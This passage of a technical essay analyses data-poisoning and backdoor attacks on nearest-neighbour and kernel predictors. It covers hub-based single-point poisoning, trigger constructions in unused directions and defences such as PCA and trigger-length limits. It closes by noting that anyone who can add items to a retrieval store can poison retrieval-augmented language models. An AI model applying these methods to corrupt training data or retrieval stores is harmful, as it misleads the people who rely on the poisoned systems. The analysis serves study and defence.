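The poison point's influence on the Nadaraya-Watson average depends on the bandwidth $h$. With a Gaussian kernel, $n=10{,}000$, $d=100$ and a test input 10 units from the mean, the poison point's expected share of the weight is at least 95% for $h=1.3$ and 36% for $h=2$, but about 1% for $h=3$. A wider bandwidth reduces the poison point's influence by averaging over many clean points, as a larger $k$ does. In kernel ridge regression with $h=2$, the poison point barely affects the prediction, because the kernel value at distance 10 is about 0.000004. The clean points are farther away and affect it even less, so the model predicts roughly zero everywhere and is useless.

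### Hubs without an attacker

Even without an attacker, some points become the nearest neighbours of unusually many others. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, drew 10,000 random points and counted how often each one appeared among the five nearest neighbours of the others. The average count is always five, but the largest counts rose from about a dozen in three dimensions to several hundred for Gaussian data in 100 dimensions. The skewness of the counts, which is zero for a symmetric distribution, rose from 0.1 in three dimensions to 2.1 in 20 and 19.2 in 100. The rank correlation between a point's count and its distance from the mean went from −0.05 to −0.87, so the points with the highest counts, called hubs, tended to be those closest to the mean.

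One part of the explanation is distance concentration, the tendency of distances in high dimensions to become almost equal. *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, 2025) illustrates it with 10,000 distances between Gaussian points in 300 dimensions, most of them around 25 and none below 20. Even the nearest neighbour is then far away. *Indexability, concentration, and VC theory* (2010) proves that in several cases, including Gaussian data and cubes, the distance to the nearest neighbour approaches the typical distance between two points for all but an exponentially small share of inputs.

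This effect appears gradually as the dimension rises. *Lower Bounds on Performance of Metric Tree Indexing Schemes* (2008) reports a median nearest-neighbour distance of 1.97 for 10,000 random points in a 50-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, compared with an average distance of 2.87 between two points. The centre of that cube is about 2.04 from a typical input, so a poison point there would be slightly farther away than the typical nearest neighbour, but it would be closer in higher dimensions.

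When distances are nearly equal, a small advantage is enough to win, and points near the mean have one for every test input. If the test input $X$ has mean zero and $z$ is a fixed training input, then

$$\mathbb E\|X-z\|^2=\mathbb E\|X\|^2+\|z\|^2,$$

so a smaller $\|z\|$ brings $z$ closer to test inputs on average. Radovanović and colleagues call this spatial centrality. Shigeto, Shimbo and Matsumoto (2018), in *A Fast and Easy Regression Technique for k-NN Classification*, measure the advantage in standard deviations of the squared distance from the mean. For standard Gaussian data, if two training points differ by $\gamma$ of these, their expected squared distances from a test input differ by $\gamma\sqrt{2d}$.

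A poison point can be a much stronger hub than any clean point because an attacker can place it exactly at the mean, where clean data almost never fall. By the same measure, the most central of 10,000 Gaussian points in 100 dimensions is typically between three and four standard deviations more central than average. A point at the mean is $\sqrt{d/2}$ standard deviations more central than average, which is about 7 in 100 dimensions and 10 in 200.

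Radovanović and colleagues also discuss a theorem that Charles Newman and Yosef Rinott published in 1985. It describes how many points have a given point as their nearest neighbour when the data's coordinates are independent. If the dimension goes to infinity first and the number of points second, this count tends to zero for a typical point while its variance tends to infinity. Almost every point is then nearest neighbour to no other point, and a few hubs are nearest neighbour to almost all the others. If the limits are taken in the opposite order, no hubs appear in any of the settings studied.

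High-dimensional data does not always have hubs. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026), in *GICDM*, drew 20,000 points evenly from the surface of a sphere in 32 dimensions and found none, although Gaussian points in the same number of dimensions had strong ones. On the sphere, no location is more central than another, and the density is the same everywhere. Salvy et al. attribute hubs to differences in density, which pull nearest neighbours towards the denser regions. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) therefore goes too far in describing hubs as a generic consequence of high-dimensional geometry that is not tied to any distribution.

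An attacker can still create a hub in data that has no natural ones. Every point on a sphere of radius 1 is at distance 1 from the centre, while two random points on it are about 1.41 apart in high dimensions. A poison point at the centre therefore has the same advantage as one at the mean of Gaussian data.

Rescaling every input to length 1 keeps poison points off the centre. If the clean data are spread evenly over the sphere, a poison point placed at any fixed location on it is nearest to an expected $1/(n+1)$ of test inputs, by symmetry. Real data are rarely so even, and Salvy and colleagues found that projecting points onto a sphere does not generally eliminate hubs. Cosine distance has the same effect as rescaling because it compares only directions. In *Down with the Hierarchy*, Munyampirwa, Lakshman and Coleman (2025) counted how often searches visited each stored vector. The counts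 were not dramatically skewed under cosine distance, even with 1,536 dimensions, but under Euclidean distance the skew grew with the dimension. These counts are for clean data, but attackers can also make hubs under cosine distance, as the section on learned embeddings explains.

### Clusters and intrinsic dimension

1-NN is a poor choice for data that form a single Gaussian cloud in 100 dimensions. If the true label is the sign of the first coordinate, 1-NN with 10,000 clean examples is right only about 60% of the time, because the nearest neighbour's first coordinate is only weakly related to the test input's. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (Ting, Washio and colleagues, 2021) summarises a 1999 analysis by Kevin Beyer and colleagues, which found that searching for a nearest neighbour in high dimensions is meaningful only if there is an exact match or the data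 form clusters. If the data form clusters, the search reliably finds a member of the right one. The attack may therefore work only where the predictor was already useless.

It doesn't. Consider ten classes in 1,000 dimensions, each a Gaussian cloud with 1,000 training examples. Suppose the centres of the clouds are 16 units from the overall mean and about 24 from each other. The typical distances from a test input are then:

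- 45 to a training example of its own class, with the nearest at about 42
- 51 to an example of another class, with the nearest at about 46 or 47
- 35 to the overall mean

Without poison, 1-NN is almost always right, but one poison point at the overall mean becomes the nearest neighbour of almost every test input from all ten classes. This happens roughly when the class centres are closer to the overall mean than examples are to their own centre. If the classes are farther apart, the attacker can capture only one class, by placing the point at its centre. With ten equally common classes, that still changes about a tenth of all predictions.

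A more serious objection is that real coordinates depend on one another. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness. A dataset's intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of independent quantities needed to describe where an example lies. Radovanović and colleagues estimated it at about 12 for a set of handwritten digits with 240 pixels each, and about 14 for a set of spoken letters with 617 features. With 10,000 examples in 12 dimensions, the bound for a poison point at the mean is over 2,600, so it is no reason to expect a takeover. If data lie close to a 12-dimensional surface, a test input can have clean neighbours much closer than the mean, no matter how many pixels there are.

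Across 50 real datasets, the skewness of the neighbour counts had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the number of coordinates and 0.80 with the estimated intrinsic dimension. Radovanović and colleagues also tested the link with intrinsic dimension directly by shuffling the values of each feature among the examples. This preserved the distribution of every feature but destroyed the dependence between them, which raised the intrinsic dimension to the full number of coordinates. The skewness rose from 1.0 to 3.1 for the 240-pixel digits and from 1.1 to 6.5 for the spoken letters. In most of the datasets, a point's neighbour count depended more on its distance from the nearest cluster centre than on its distance from the overall mean.

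A 784-pixel image dataset is therefore much less exposed than a 784-dimensional Gaussian cloud. How exposed it is depends on the data, and theory alone doesn't determine it.

### Attacks on a known set of targets

Vartanian and colleagues tested one-point attacks on synthetic data and larger attacks on real data. Their attacker knows the training set and the target inputs. Under 1-NN, a poison point captures a target if it is placed inside a certain ball around that target, so the best position lies in as many of these balls as possible.

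For k-NN, they find the radius of each ball by relabelling the target's $k$ neighbours one at a time, starting with the farthest, until the vote produces the label the attacker wants. The ball extends to the last neighbour relabelled, though capturing the target may take several copies of the poison point.

In high dimensions these balls overlap heavily. A target's nearest clean neighbour is almost as far away as any other point, so the ball is large enough to reach towards the middle of the data. The attacker can do even better by placing the poison point at the mean of the targets instead of the mean of all the data. With ten Gaussian targets in 32 dimensions, their mean is about 5.4 from each of them, while two random points are about 8 apart.

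The table shows how many of ten targets received the attacker's label after the best possible one-point attack on Gaussian data under Euclidean distance.

| Dimensions | 8 training points | 32 training points | 128 training points | Average over all sizes tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 2.72 |
| 4 | 4.7 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 3.68 |
| 8 | 7.6 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 5.32 |
| 16 | 9.7 | 8.9 | 6.1 | 8.34 |
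| 32 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.00 |

More training data weakened the attack in up to 16 dimensions, but in 32 dimensions, 16 times as much data made no difference. Points spread evenly over a cube gave almost the same results. The pattern agrees with the threshold of order $\log n$, although these training sets are tiny.

The proof that finding the best location is NP-hard shows how much this hardness depends on dimension. Vartanian and colleagues start from a known hard problem, finding the largest set of vertices in a graph with no two joined by an edge. They use one dimension for each vertex, so a graph with 1,000 vertices needs 1,000 dimensions. Each vertex $i$ becomes a ball in which coordinate $i$ is never negative, and each edge between $i$ and $j$ becomes a ball in which coordinates $i$ and $j$ add up to less than zero. A point inside the balls of two joined vertices therefore lies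 outside the ball of their edge. They repeat each edge ball enough times that the point inside the most balls never misses one, so that point identifies the largest set of unjoined vertices.

In practice an attacker needs only a good location. On Gaussian data the attacker can use the mean without searching. For other data, Vartanian and colleagues wrote an algorithm that first looks for pairs of overlapping balls, then triples and so on. It considers a larger group only if all the smaller groups within it overlap. The attacker can stop at any time and use the best location found so far. To place several points, the attacker repeats the search after each one. For 1-NN, if every search finds the best single location, this method captures at least 63% as many targets as the best joint placement.

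They ran the attack against 1-NN on two real datasets, MNIST, with 10,000 training images of handwritten digits at 784 pixels each, and a set of 6,000 sensor recordings of people in six everyday activities, with 561 features each. Each attack had 50 targets from a single class and one minute of computing time per poison point, on machines with 128 cores. With ten poison points, the attacker changed the predictions for over half of the targets in both datasets. On MNIST, those ten points were 0.1% of the training set, and ten random draws from the clean distribution would have captured about 0.1% of inputs.

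These experiments support the concern about real data, but they don't demonstrate a takeover by one point. The attacker knew all 50 targets and chose them from one class, so their balls were likely to overlap. Vartanian and colleagues scored only those targets, so we can't tell how many new images of the same digit the poison points would have captured. An attacker who didn't know the targets could use similar images instead, with success depending on how closely those images resembled the real targets.

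### Reducing the dimension

If having many dimensions helps the attacker, the user can try to remove some of them. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the data vary most and describes each example by its position along the first few of these directions. The table shows the error rate of 1-NN without poison after Vartanian and colleagues applied PCA, and how much of the data's variance remained.

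| Dimensions kept | MNIST error | MNIST variance | Activity error | Activity variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.2% | 100% | 8.7% | 100% |
| 128 | 11.1% | 93.6% | 8.1% | 98.3% |
| 32 | 10.3% | 74.5% | 11.1% | 89.1% |
| 8 | 20.1% | 43.8% | 21.7% | 77.4% |
| 2 | 61.3% | 16.9% | 43.1% | 66.1% |

Using PCA to reduce MNIST to 32 dimensions lowered the attacker's score by 26% with one poison point and by 12% with 20, with almost no loss of accuracy. On the activity data, the score fell by only 8% to 11% and the error rate rose by more than a quarter. Each error rate comes from 1,000 test examples, so differences of about one percentage point may be noise. PCA to 32 dimensions is therefore a partial defence for MNIST but a poor one for the activity data. Keeping only eight dimensions weakens the attack further, but it doubles the error rate on both datasets.

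Work on natural hubs may explain why the benefit is limited. When Radovanović and colleagues used PCA to remove dimensions from real datasets, the skewness of the neighbour counts hardly changed until only a small percentage of the features remained, then dropped suddenly. They interpret this point as the intrinsic dimension, below which PCA starts to discard information about the distances between examples. Removing redundant coordinates changes little because they contribute little to those distances.

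The trade-off disappears when the extra dimensions are mostly noise. Reducing Madelon, an artificial dataset made for a 2003 competition to test feature selection, to eight dimensions lowered the error rate of 1-NN from 34.7% to 18.0%, and Vartanian and colleagues report that the attack weakened as well. The user must also compute the PCA directions from trusted data or limit how extreme an example can be, because a single remote poison point can otherwise pull a direction towards itself and change the distances between all the other examples.

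Another option is to keep all the dimensions and correct the distances. Salvy and colleagues review a method that divides the distance between two points by $\sqrt{\mu_i\mu_j}$, where $\mu_i$ is the average distance from point $i$ to its own nearest neighbours. Central points have small $\mu$, so the correction makes them relatively farther from other points. For example, with 10,000 Gaussian points in 100 dimensions and ten neighbours in each average, the poison at the mean is 10 from a typical test input and the nearest clean point is about 10.9. After the correction, these distances are roughly 1.07 and 1.00, so the clean point is nearer. But by 200 dimensions the two corrected distances are about equal, and in higher dimensions the poison is nearer again. Salvy and colleagues prefer to repeat the correction until $\mu$ is the same for every point, which should remove more of the poison's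 advantage. Hervé Jégou and colleagues developed this repeated correction for image retrieval. Salvy and colleagues adapted it to evaluate models that generate images or other data, and did not test it against poisoning.

A user can also look for hubs. Radovanović and colleagues count how often each training point is among the $k$ nearest neighbours of training points with a different label, and reduce its vote exponentially as this count rises above the average. This made k-NN more accurate on six clean datasets. A poison point at the mean of high-dimensional Gaussian data would be a neighbour of nearly every training example. If there were two equally common classes, about half of those examples would have the other label. The poison point's count would then be dozens of standard deviations above the average, so its vote would have almost no weight, even if the attacker added a few copies.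 But an attacker who only wants to capture 50 known targets can use a less conspicuous location.

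## Trigger placement: moving test inputs to the poison point

Premise 3 of the argument from locality is that the attacker cannot move test inputs towards the poison point. A backdoor attacker can, by adding a fixed trigger vector $\eta$ to them. Every triggered input may then fall in the poison point's region of influence, even if no clean input does.

### A poison point in an unused direction

Suppose the clean data have an unused direction, along which they do not vary, such as the value of a corner pixel that is black in every image. The attacker picks a base point $b$ among the clean data, places the poison point at $b+\eta$ with $\eta$ along the unused direction, and later adds the same $\eta$ to test inputs.

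Let $x$ be a clean test input and $x_i$ a clean training input. Their difference has no component along $\eta$, so by Pythagoras' theorem

$$\|x+\eta-x_i\|^2=\|x-x_i\|^2+\|\eta\|^2.$$

The distance from the triggered input to the poison point is just $\|x-b\|$, because both have moved by $\eta$. Write $\ell(x)$ for the distance from $x$ to its nearest clean training point. Under 1-NN, the triggered input gets the poison point's label exactly when

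$$\|\eta\|^2>\|x-b\|^2-\ell(x)^2.$$

A long enough trigger therefore works for every input, whatever the base point.

Without the trigger, the squared distance from $x$ to the poison point is $\|x-b\|^2+\|\eta\|^2$. If the attacker chooses a clean training point as the base, $\ell(x)$ is at most $\|x-b\|$, so the poison point captures no clean test input at any height, and accuracy on clean test inputs is unchanged.

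The trigger also has no effect on 1-NN without the poison point. It adds the same amount to the squared distance between the test input and every clean training point, so the nearest point stays the nearest and $f_D(x+\eta)=f_D(x)$. Every changed prediction is therefore due to the poison, which distinguishes this attack from an adversarial example.

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, two images are typically 10 apart, and an image's nearest neighbour is typically 6 away. With an ordinary image as the base, the squared length of the trigger must exceed $100-36=64$, so the attacker has to turn just over 64 black pixels white, roughly an 8-by-8 patch. If the mean image is 7 from a typical image, using it as the base reduces the requirement to $49-36=13$, and a 4-by-4 patch is enough. In the high-dimensional Gaussian data of the previous section, the mean is closer than the nearest clean point,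 so this difference is negative and the attacker needs no trigger.

### Eleven points on a line

Suppose the clean training points all have label 0 and lie at the integers from 0 to 10 on a horizontal line in the plane. Test inputs are spread evenly along the line between 0 and 10, so the clean data doesn't vary in the vertical direction. The attacker adds one poison point with label 1 directly above 5.

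If the poison point is at height 5 and the trigger lifts inputs by 5, the poison point is the nearest neighbour of every triggered input except those at exactly 0 or 10, which are equally close to a clean point. For example, the triggered input at 1.3 is 3.7 from the poison point and 5.01 from the clean point at 1. Clean inputs are unaffected, since each is at least 5 from the poison point and at most 0.5 from a clean point.

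With both heights reduced to 1, the input at 1.3 is 3.7 from the poison point but only 1.04 from the clean point at 1. The poison now captures only inputs between 4 and 6, or 20% of the total. Each further unit of height extends this range by one unit on either side, until height 5 covers the whole line. Densely sampled data behave in about the same way. Because $\ell(x)$ is small, one poison point captures the inputs within about $\|\eta\|$ of its base. To capture every input, the trigger must be about as long as the distance from the base to the farthest input.

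### Cells without an end

The trigger does not have to match the height of the poison point. If the poison point is at height $a$ and the trigger lifts inputs by $s$, the squared distance to the poison point is $\|x-b\|^2+(s-a)^2$, and the squared distance to the nearest clean point is $\ell(x)^2+s^2$. The poison wins when

$$a(2s-a)>\|x-b\|^2-\ell(x)^2.$$

For any fixed $a>0$, the left-hand side grows without limit as $s$ increases. A poison point at height 1 captures only a fifth of the inputs lifted by 1, but all inputs lifted by more than 13.

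This follows from the Voronoi cells. Before the attack, the cell of the clean point at 3 is the vertical strip between 2.5 and 3.5, extending infinitely up and down. The poison point cuts off the top of every strip. Its own cell is narrow near the line but widens with height, so it eventually contains the point directly above any given input. The attacker can therefore keep the poison point close to the clean data and shift the test inputs farther instead, so removing outliers from the training data does not prevent this attack.

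Placing the poison point farther away cannot make up for a short trigger in the same way. For a fixed $s$, the left-hand side is largest at $a=s$, where it equals $s^2$, and it falls to zero at $a=2s$. If the trigger lifts inputs by only 5, a poison point above height 10 captures none of them, because they are still closer to the line than to the poison point. Limiting how far test inputs can move therefore limits the attack, wherever the attacker puts the poison point.

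Linear models behave similarly, but for another reason. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, fix the strength of the test trigger and vary the strength of the trigger in the poisoned training examples. They prove for several types of loss that the model's response to the trigger peaks at a finite training strength and then declines. The response declines because strongly triggered examples are so easy to classify that they hardly affect the fit. Flynn and colleagues observed the same peak in a neural network trained on two classes of CIFAR-10 photographs with 5% of the data poisoned.

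### Triggers that land among clean points

A trigger helps the attacker much less if it keeps inputs within the range of the data. Suppose the poison point lies on the line itself, at 5.5. Its cell runs from 5.25 to 5.75 and contains 5% of clean test inputs. A trigger that adds 3 to the horizontal position moves the inputs between 2.25 and 2.75 into this cell, and these are also 5% of the test inputs. The other triggered inputs land nearest to clean points.

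In general, the share of triggered inputs that land in the cell equals the mass of the cell shifted by $-\eta$. The shift changes which inputs the poison captures, but it hardly changes how many if the data are about equally dense in both places. The bounds for ordinary inputs then apply to triggered inputs with little loss.

If the clean data had two classes, such a trigger could still cause errors by moving inputs from one class into the other, but those errors would occur even without a poison point.

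The attacker can also move inputs horizontally beyond the data. If the poison point is at 11, its cell includes everything beyond 10.5, and a trigger slightly larger than 10.5 moves every input there. Without the poison point, all of those inputs would get the label of the clean point at 10, so the trigger alone is enough to give them the same label, and the poison only determines which label that is.

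### Which local rules resist

Other local predictors differ greatly in how they respond to the same attack. The table again uses a poison point at height 5, a trigger of 5, and clean labels that are all 0.

| Rule | Triggered inputs that get the poison's label |
|---|---|
| 1-NN | 100% |
| k-NN, $k=3$ | 0% |
| Radius-neighbour, $r=1$, abstains if no neighbours | 20% |
| Nadaraya-Watson, Gaussian, $h=1$, cut-off ½ | 97% |
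| Kernel ridge regression, Gaussian, $h=1$, $\lambda=0.1$, cut-off ½ | 22% |

Under k-NN with $k=3$, the poison point is the nearest neighbour of every triggered input, but the two nearest clean points outvote it, whatever the trigger length. If the points up to 5 had label 0 and the rest had label 1, the poison would flip inputs between 5 and 5.5, because their two nearest clean points have different labels. A second copy of the poison point would give the attacker two of the three votes, and so control of the prediction for every triggered input.

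The radius-neighbour rule resists because each training point affects only predictions within distance 1 of it. No clean point is that close to a triggered input, so the rule abstains except on inputs between 4 and 6, which are within reach of the poison point. To cover the whole line, the attacker needs five poison points at height 5, spaced 2 apart. The user would need the same number of clean points to keep the rule from abstaining on the line.

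Kernel ridge regression gives a similar result without a sharp edge. At a triggered input the prediction is about $0.91\,e^{-(x-5)^2/2}$, which exceeds one half only within 1.09 of the base point and falls towards 0 beyond that. The Nadaraya-Watson average uses the same Gaussian weights but divides by their total, so a poison point dominates the prediction even from far away, provided the clean points are farther still. If both the poison point and the trigger are at height 10, the figure for Nadaraya-Watson rises to 100%, while those for k-NN, the radius rule and ridge regression stay the same.

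These defences depend on careful setup. Ridge regression loses its protection if the user codes the classes as −1 and +1 and predicts from the sign. If a radius rule returns class 0 instead of abstaining, an attacker who wants class 0 can get it without any poison by moving the input far from the data.

### Poisoning a fixed share of the data

*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Xian and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who can poison many more training examples. The attacker poisons each example with probability $\phi$, adding $\eta$ to its input and changing its label to 0. The poison points are therefore ordinary inputs shifted by $\eta$, and their number grows with the training set.

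Their theorems compare three risks, which for squared error are average squared gaps between a predicted probability and the correct one. $R_{\text{clean}}$ is the poisoned model's risk on clean inputs. $R_{\text{trigger}}$ is its risk on triggered inputs, for which "correct" means the attacker's label. $R_{\text{mix}}$ is its risk on inputs from the same mixture as the poisoned training data, and for many standard methods it tends to zero as data accumulate. Let $T$ be the probability, for whichever class makes it larger, that a clean input lies at least $\|\eta\|/4$ from its class mean, measured along the trigger. Then

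$$R_{\text{clean}}\le\frac{R_{\text{mix}}+C\,T}{1-\phi},\qquad R_{\text{trigger}}\le\frac{R_{\text{mix}}+C\,T}{\phi},$$

where $C$ is a constant. The theorem requires the trigger to be at least four times as long as the gap between the class means along its direction, which always holds for a trigger at right angles to that gap.

$T$ measures how much the clean and shifted data can overlap. Where they overlap, the training set has both true labels and the attacker's label for similar inputs, and more data of the same kind cannot resolve the conflict. A matching lower bound shows that some error must remain if clean data are dense one trigger length away from the class mean.

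For Gaussian data, a trigger of a given length works best along the direction in which the clean data vary least, because $T$ is smallest there. The proof shows only that this direction minimises the bounds on the two risks, so the exact optimum may differ slightly. Flynn and colleagues reach the same conclusion for linear models with squared loss.

Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if both of the poisoned model's risks stay within a constant factor of the clean model's risk as $n$ grows. If the clean model's risk shrinks like $n^{-\gamma}$, the overlap has to shrink as fast. The tail of a Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ falls roughly like $e^{-c\|\eta\|^2/\sigma^2}$, so the trigger's squared length must grow in proportion to $\ln n$. They prove that an attack in the best direction succeeds when $\|\eta\|^2$ is above $32\sigma^2\gamma\ln n$ and fails when it is below about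 $2\sigma^2\gamma\ln n$. Going from 100 to a million training examples multiplies the required length by only $\sqrt3$, or about 1.7.

If the data have an unused direction, $T$ is zero for every trigger along it, and an arbitrarily short trigger succeeds. Wang and colleagues offer this as an explanation for backdoor triggers that people cannot see. The result holds in the limit of infinite data and assumes that the learner predicts the poisoned mixture about as well as it would have predicted clean data. A distance-based predictor will blur two nearly touching layers together until there is enough data to separate them.

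One experiment tested the theory with kernel smoothing (the Nadaraya-Watson average) in two dimensions. The class means were $(-3,0)$ and $(3,0)$, and the variances were 3 horizontally and ½ vertically. About 20 of the 100 training examples were poisoned, and cross-validation chose the bandwidth. Over 20 repetitions, longer triggers lowered the error on both clean and triggered inputs, and vertical triggers gave the lowest error on triggered inputs. A vertical trigger of length 5 moves inputs by about seven standard deviations, while one of length 1 moves them by 1.4.

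The experiment can't show that low variance is the reason, because the vertical direction is also perpendicular to the line between the class means. A horizontal trigger can move inputs from one class into the other, where nearby training points have contrary labels, and this would happen even if the variances were equal.

### Why one point needs a longer trigger

The condition for 1-NN explains why a short trigger can be enough when a fixed share of the training data is poisoned. With several poison points, the condition depends on the distance from $x$ to the nearest of their base points. On the line of eleven points, five poison points at height 1, above 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, capture every triggered input (apart from ties). A single poison point must be at height 5, with a trigger of matching length, to do the same.

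Suppose the clean data fill an $m$-dimensional surface, and the attacker spreads $J$ base points evenly over it. The distance from an input to the nearest base point, and therefore the required trigger length, shrinks in proportion to $J^{-1/m}$. On a ten-dimensional surface, halving the trigger length takes about a thousand times as many poison points.

In Wang and colleagues' setting, $J$ is about $\phi n$, so the nearest base is roughly $((1-\phi)/\phi)^{1/m}$ times as far away as the nearest clean point. This factor does not depend on $n$. With 5% poison on a two-dimensional surface, it is 4.4, so a trigger a little over four times the typical distance to the nearest clean point is enough. That distance tends to zero as data accumulate, and the trigger can shrink with it. With one poison point, $\phi$ is about $1/n$ and the factor grows like $n^{1/m}$. This growth exactly offsets the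 shrinking distances, so the trigger's length has to match the width of the data even as $n$ grows.

Peinemann and colleagues note that the bound on $R_{\text{trigger}}$ is also useless for one poison point, because dividing by $\phi$ then means multiplying by $n$. For k-NN and kernel methods, Wang and colleagues give a typical risk of order $n^{-2/(p+2)}$ in $p$ dimensions, so the bound grows like $n^{p/(p+2)}$ and can't show whether one point is harmful.

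Their experiments with digit images show that neural networks can behave very differently from 1-NN. The trigger set a 2-by-2 corner patch to a brightness of 5 out of 255. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, this patch has a Euclidean length of only 0.04, so it hardly changes the distance between two images. Yet the networks gave the attacker's label to 41% of triggered images when 0.1% of the data was poisoned, and to 92% when 1% was poisoned. With 1% poisoned, 1-NN would return a poison point's label for about 1% of images, with or without the patch.

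### Scaling can lengthen a short trigger

Distances also depend on how the user scales the features. Many users standardise their data, dividing each feature by its standard deviation so that no feature dominates because of its units. If a feature is constant in the $n$ clean examples, a single poison point with a different value supplies all of its variation. After standardisation, the poison point differs from the clean data by

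$$\frac{n+1}{\sqrt n}$$

standard deviations, however small the original difference was.

In the eleven-point example, suppose the poison point and trigger have height 0.001. Standardisation turns this height into 3.6, while the distance from 5 to either end of the line becomes 1.65. The single poison point then captures every triggered input, even though the trigger is imperceptible. With 10,000 clean examples, the standardised height is about 100, which is enough for the same attack to work on most datasets with fewer than several thousand standardised features. The user can prevent this by computing the scales from trusted data and dropping features that are constant in that data.

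### Locality helps to hide the backdoor

In *Understanding Backdoor Attacks through the Adaptability Hypothesis*, Xian, Wang and colleagues (2023) start from kernel methods and suggest that, in effective backdoor attacks generally, adding the poisoned data has little effect on predictions for the original data, provided the two are far apart. They support this "adaptability hypothesis" with experiments on neural networks.

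Peinemann and colleagues describe a theorem from that work on kernel smoothing with a particular Gaussian distribution. As the dataset grows, a strong trigger can make up for a small share of poison, with no error on triggered inputs and no harm to clean predictions. In the eleven-point example, an extreme case, one poison point is enough.

The adaptability hypothesis resembles Premise 1 of the argument from locality, but here locality helps the attacker. If a training point affects only nearby inputs, a poison point far from the clean data cannot reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, so a user who checks accuracy on clean test data will not notice the attack. With a less local predictor, the poison point might cause errors on ordinary inputs that reveal the attack.

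### A vanishing share of poison under k-NN

Wang and colleagues do not settle when a backdoor can succeed as the poisoned share tends to zero. They conjecture that the answer depends on the data and the learner, and suggest that for k-NN it may depend on how $k$ compares with the poisoned share.

If an input's clean neighbours all have the same label, the attacker needs more than $k/2$ poison points among its $k$ nearest neighbours to change the prediction. In an unused direction, that number is also sufficient if the trigger is long enough, because all the poison points are then closer to the triggered input than any clean point is. The critical share of poisoned training data is therefore about $k/(2n)$.

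When $k$ grows at the usual rate of $n^{2/(p+2)}$, this share tends to zero. In two dimensions, ignoring constants, $k$ is 100 for 10,000 examples, so 51 poison points are enough, or about 0.5% of the data. For a million examples, $k$ is 1,000 and 501 poison points are enough, or about 0.05%.

Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the predicted probability approaches the attacker's label, which is stricter than winning the vote. Poison points must therefore fill nearly all $k$ places, but this only roughly doubles the share of poison points needed. Short triggers are harder to analyse because enough base points must lie within about one trigger length of each input. The general case, with noisy labels and data without an unused direction, remains open.

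### 1-NN and the one-poison hypothesis

The one-poison hypothesis is the claim that an attacker with little knowledge of the data can plant a backdoor with a single poison point, without significantly harming clean predictions. Peinemann and colleagues prove versions of it for linear models and ReLU neural networks. With unrestricted triggers, 1-NN also satisfies the hypothesis, even if the data have no unused direction. This holds even though each training point matters only nearby, a property that makes such predictors look like natural counterexamples.

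Suppose all clean inputs lie within distance $R$ of the origin. The attacker places the poison point $x_p$ more than $3R$ from the origin, in any direction, and uses $\mathrm{patch}(x)=x+x_p$.

- A triggered input is at most $R$ from the poison point and more than $R$ from every clean training point, so it gets the attacker's label.
- A clean test input is at most $2R$ from any clean training point and more than $2R$ from the poison point, so its prediction does not change.

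The attack fails with probability zero and does not damage clean predictions. The attacker needs to know only $R$, not the number of training examples.

The Nadaraya-Watson average gives way to the same construction if the trigger is somewhat longer. With a Gaussian kernel, the poison point outweighs all $n$ clean points together when

$$(\|x_p\|-2R)^2-R^2>2h^2\ln n.$$

With 50,000 examples and a bandwidth as large as $R$, which would blur almost the whole dataset together, a distance of $7R$ is enough.

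1-NN therefore refutes the hypothesis only if the trigger is limited in some way. Without a limit, the hypothesis can also become trivial, because the general definition of a backdoor allows $\mathrm{patch}$ to be any function, including one that discards the input and always returns $x_p$. Any predictor that reproduces the poison point's label then counts as having a backdoor. The attacker would not even need the poison, and could instead replace every input with a clean example that the model already assigns to the desired class.

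Adding a long trigger to an input has almost the same effect as replacing the input. After a shift of $100R$, any two triggered inputs are at most $2R$ apart and about $100R$ from the clean data. The differences between the original inputs remain, but they hardly affect the triggered inputs' distances to the training points.

### Limits that make the question meaningful

One sensible requirement is that the trigger leave the clean predictor's answers unchanged on most inputs, i.e. $f_D(\mathrm{patch}(x))=f_D(x)$. This rules out triggers that replace the input or shift it into another class, and ensures that the poison causes the errors. Under this requirement, 1-NN is still vulnerable, because a trigger of any length in an unused direction satisfies it, whereas for k-NN with $k=3$, a single poison point in an unused direction can flip only inputs whose clean neighbours have different labels.

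A limit on length is more effective. Suppose the trigger can move an input by at most $\varepsilon$ in any direction. If a poison point at $x_p$ captures $x+\eta$ under 1-NN, two applications of the triangle inequality give

$$\|x-x_p\|<\ell(x)+2\varepsilon.$$

The attacker can then capture only inputs that were already near the poison point, even if they tailor the trigger to each input. If 50,000 training points are spread evenly over a unit square and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the attacker can capture at most about 0.15% of inputs. In high dimensions the inequality excludes far fewer inputs, because $\ell(x)$ may be almost as large as the distance between any two points.

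The right value of $\varepsilon$ depends on the application. A sticker on a road sign can cover only part of it, and pixel values have a fixed range. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and 16 pixels are always black, a trigger confined to those pixels can have length at most 4. In the earlier image example, that length was enough when the base was the mean image but not when it was an ordinary image. For inputs such as raw sensor readings, the range may be too wide to restrict the attacker much, so the user has to set a limit and reject test inputs that exceed it.

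Users can also remove unused directions before computing distances, by projecting every input onto the directions in which trusted data vary. In the eleven-point example, this deletes the vertical coordinate and the trigger with it. The poison point then lands on the clean point at 5, where it can change a prediction only if a tie is broken in its favour. The projection keeps directions in which the clean data vary only slightly, and an attack along them still depends on how far the attacker can move a test input.

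## Nearest-neighbour search over learned embeddings

Many search systems apply a nearest-neighbour rule to coordinates computed by a neural network. The network, called an encoder, turns each stored item, such as a passage of text or an image, into a list of several hundred numbers called an embedding. Developers train the encoder to give related items similar embeddings. When a user enters a query, the system embeds it and returns the $k$ stored items whose embeddings are most similar to the query's. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model then generates an answer from the question and those items.

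Anyone who can add an item to the store, such as by editing a wiki or sending an email, can add a poison point. The item's content takes the place of a label, because the system returns the content of the nearest item just as 1-NN returns the label of the nearest point.

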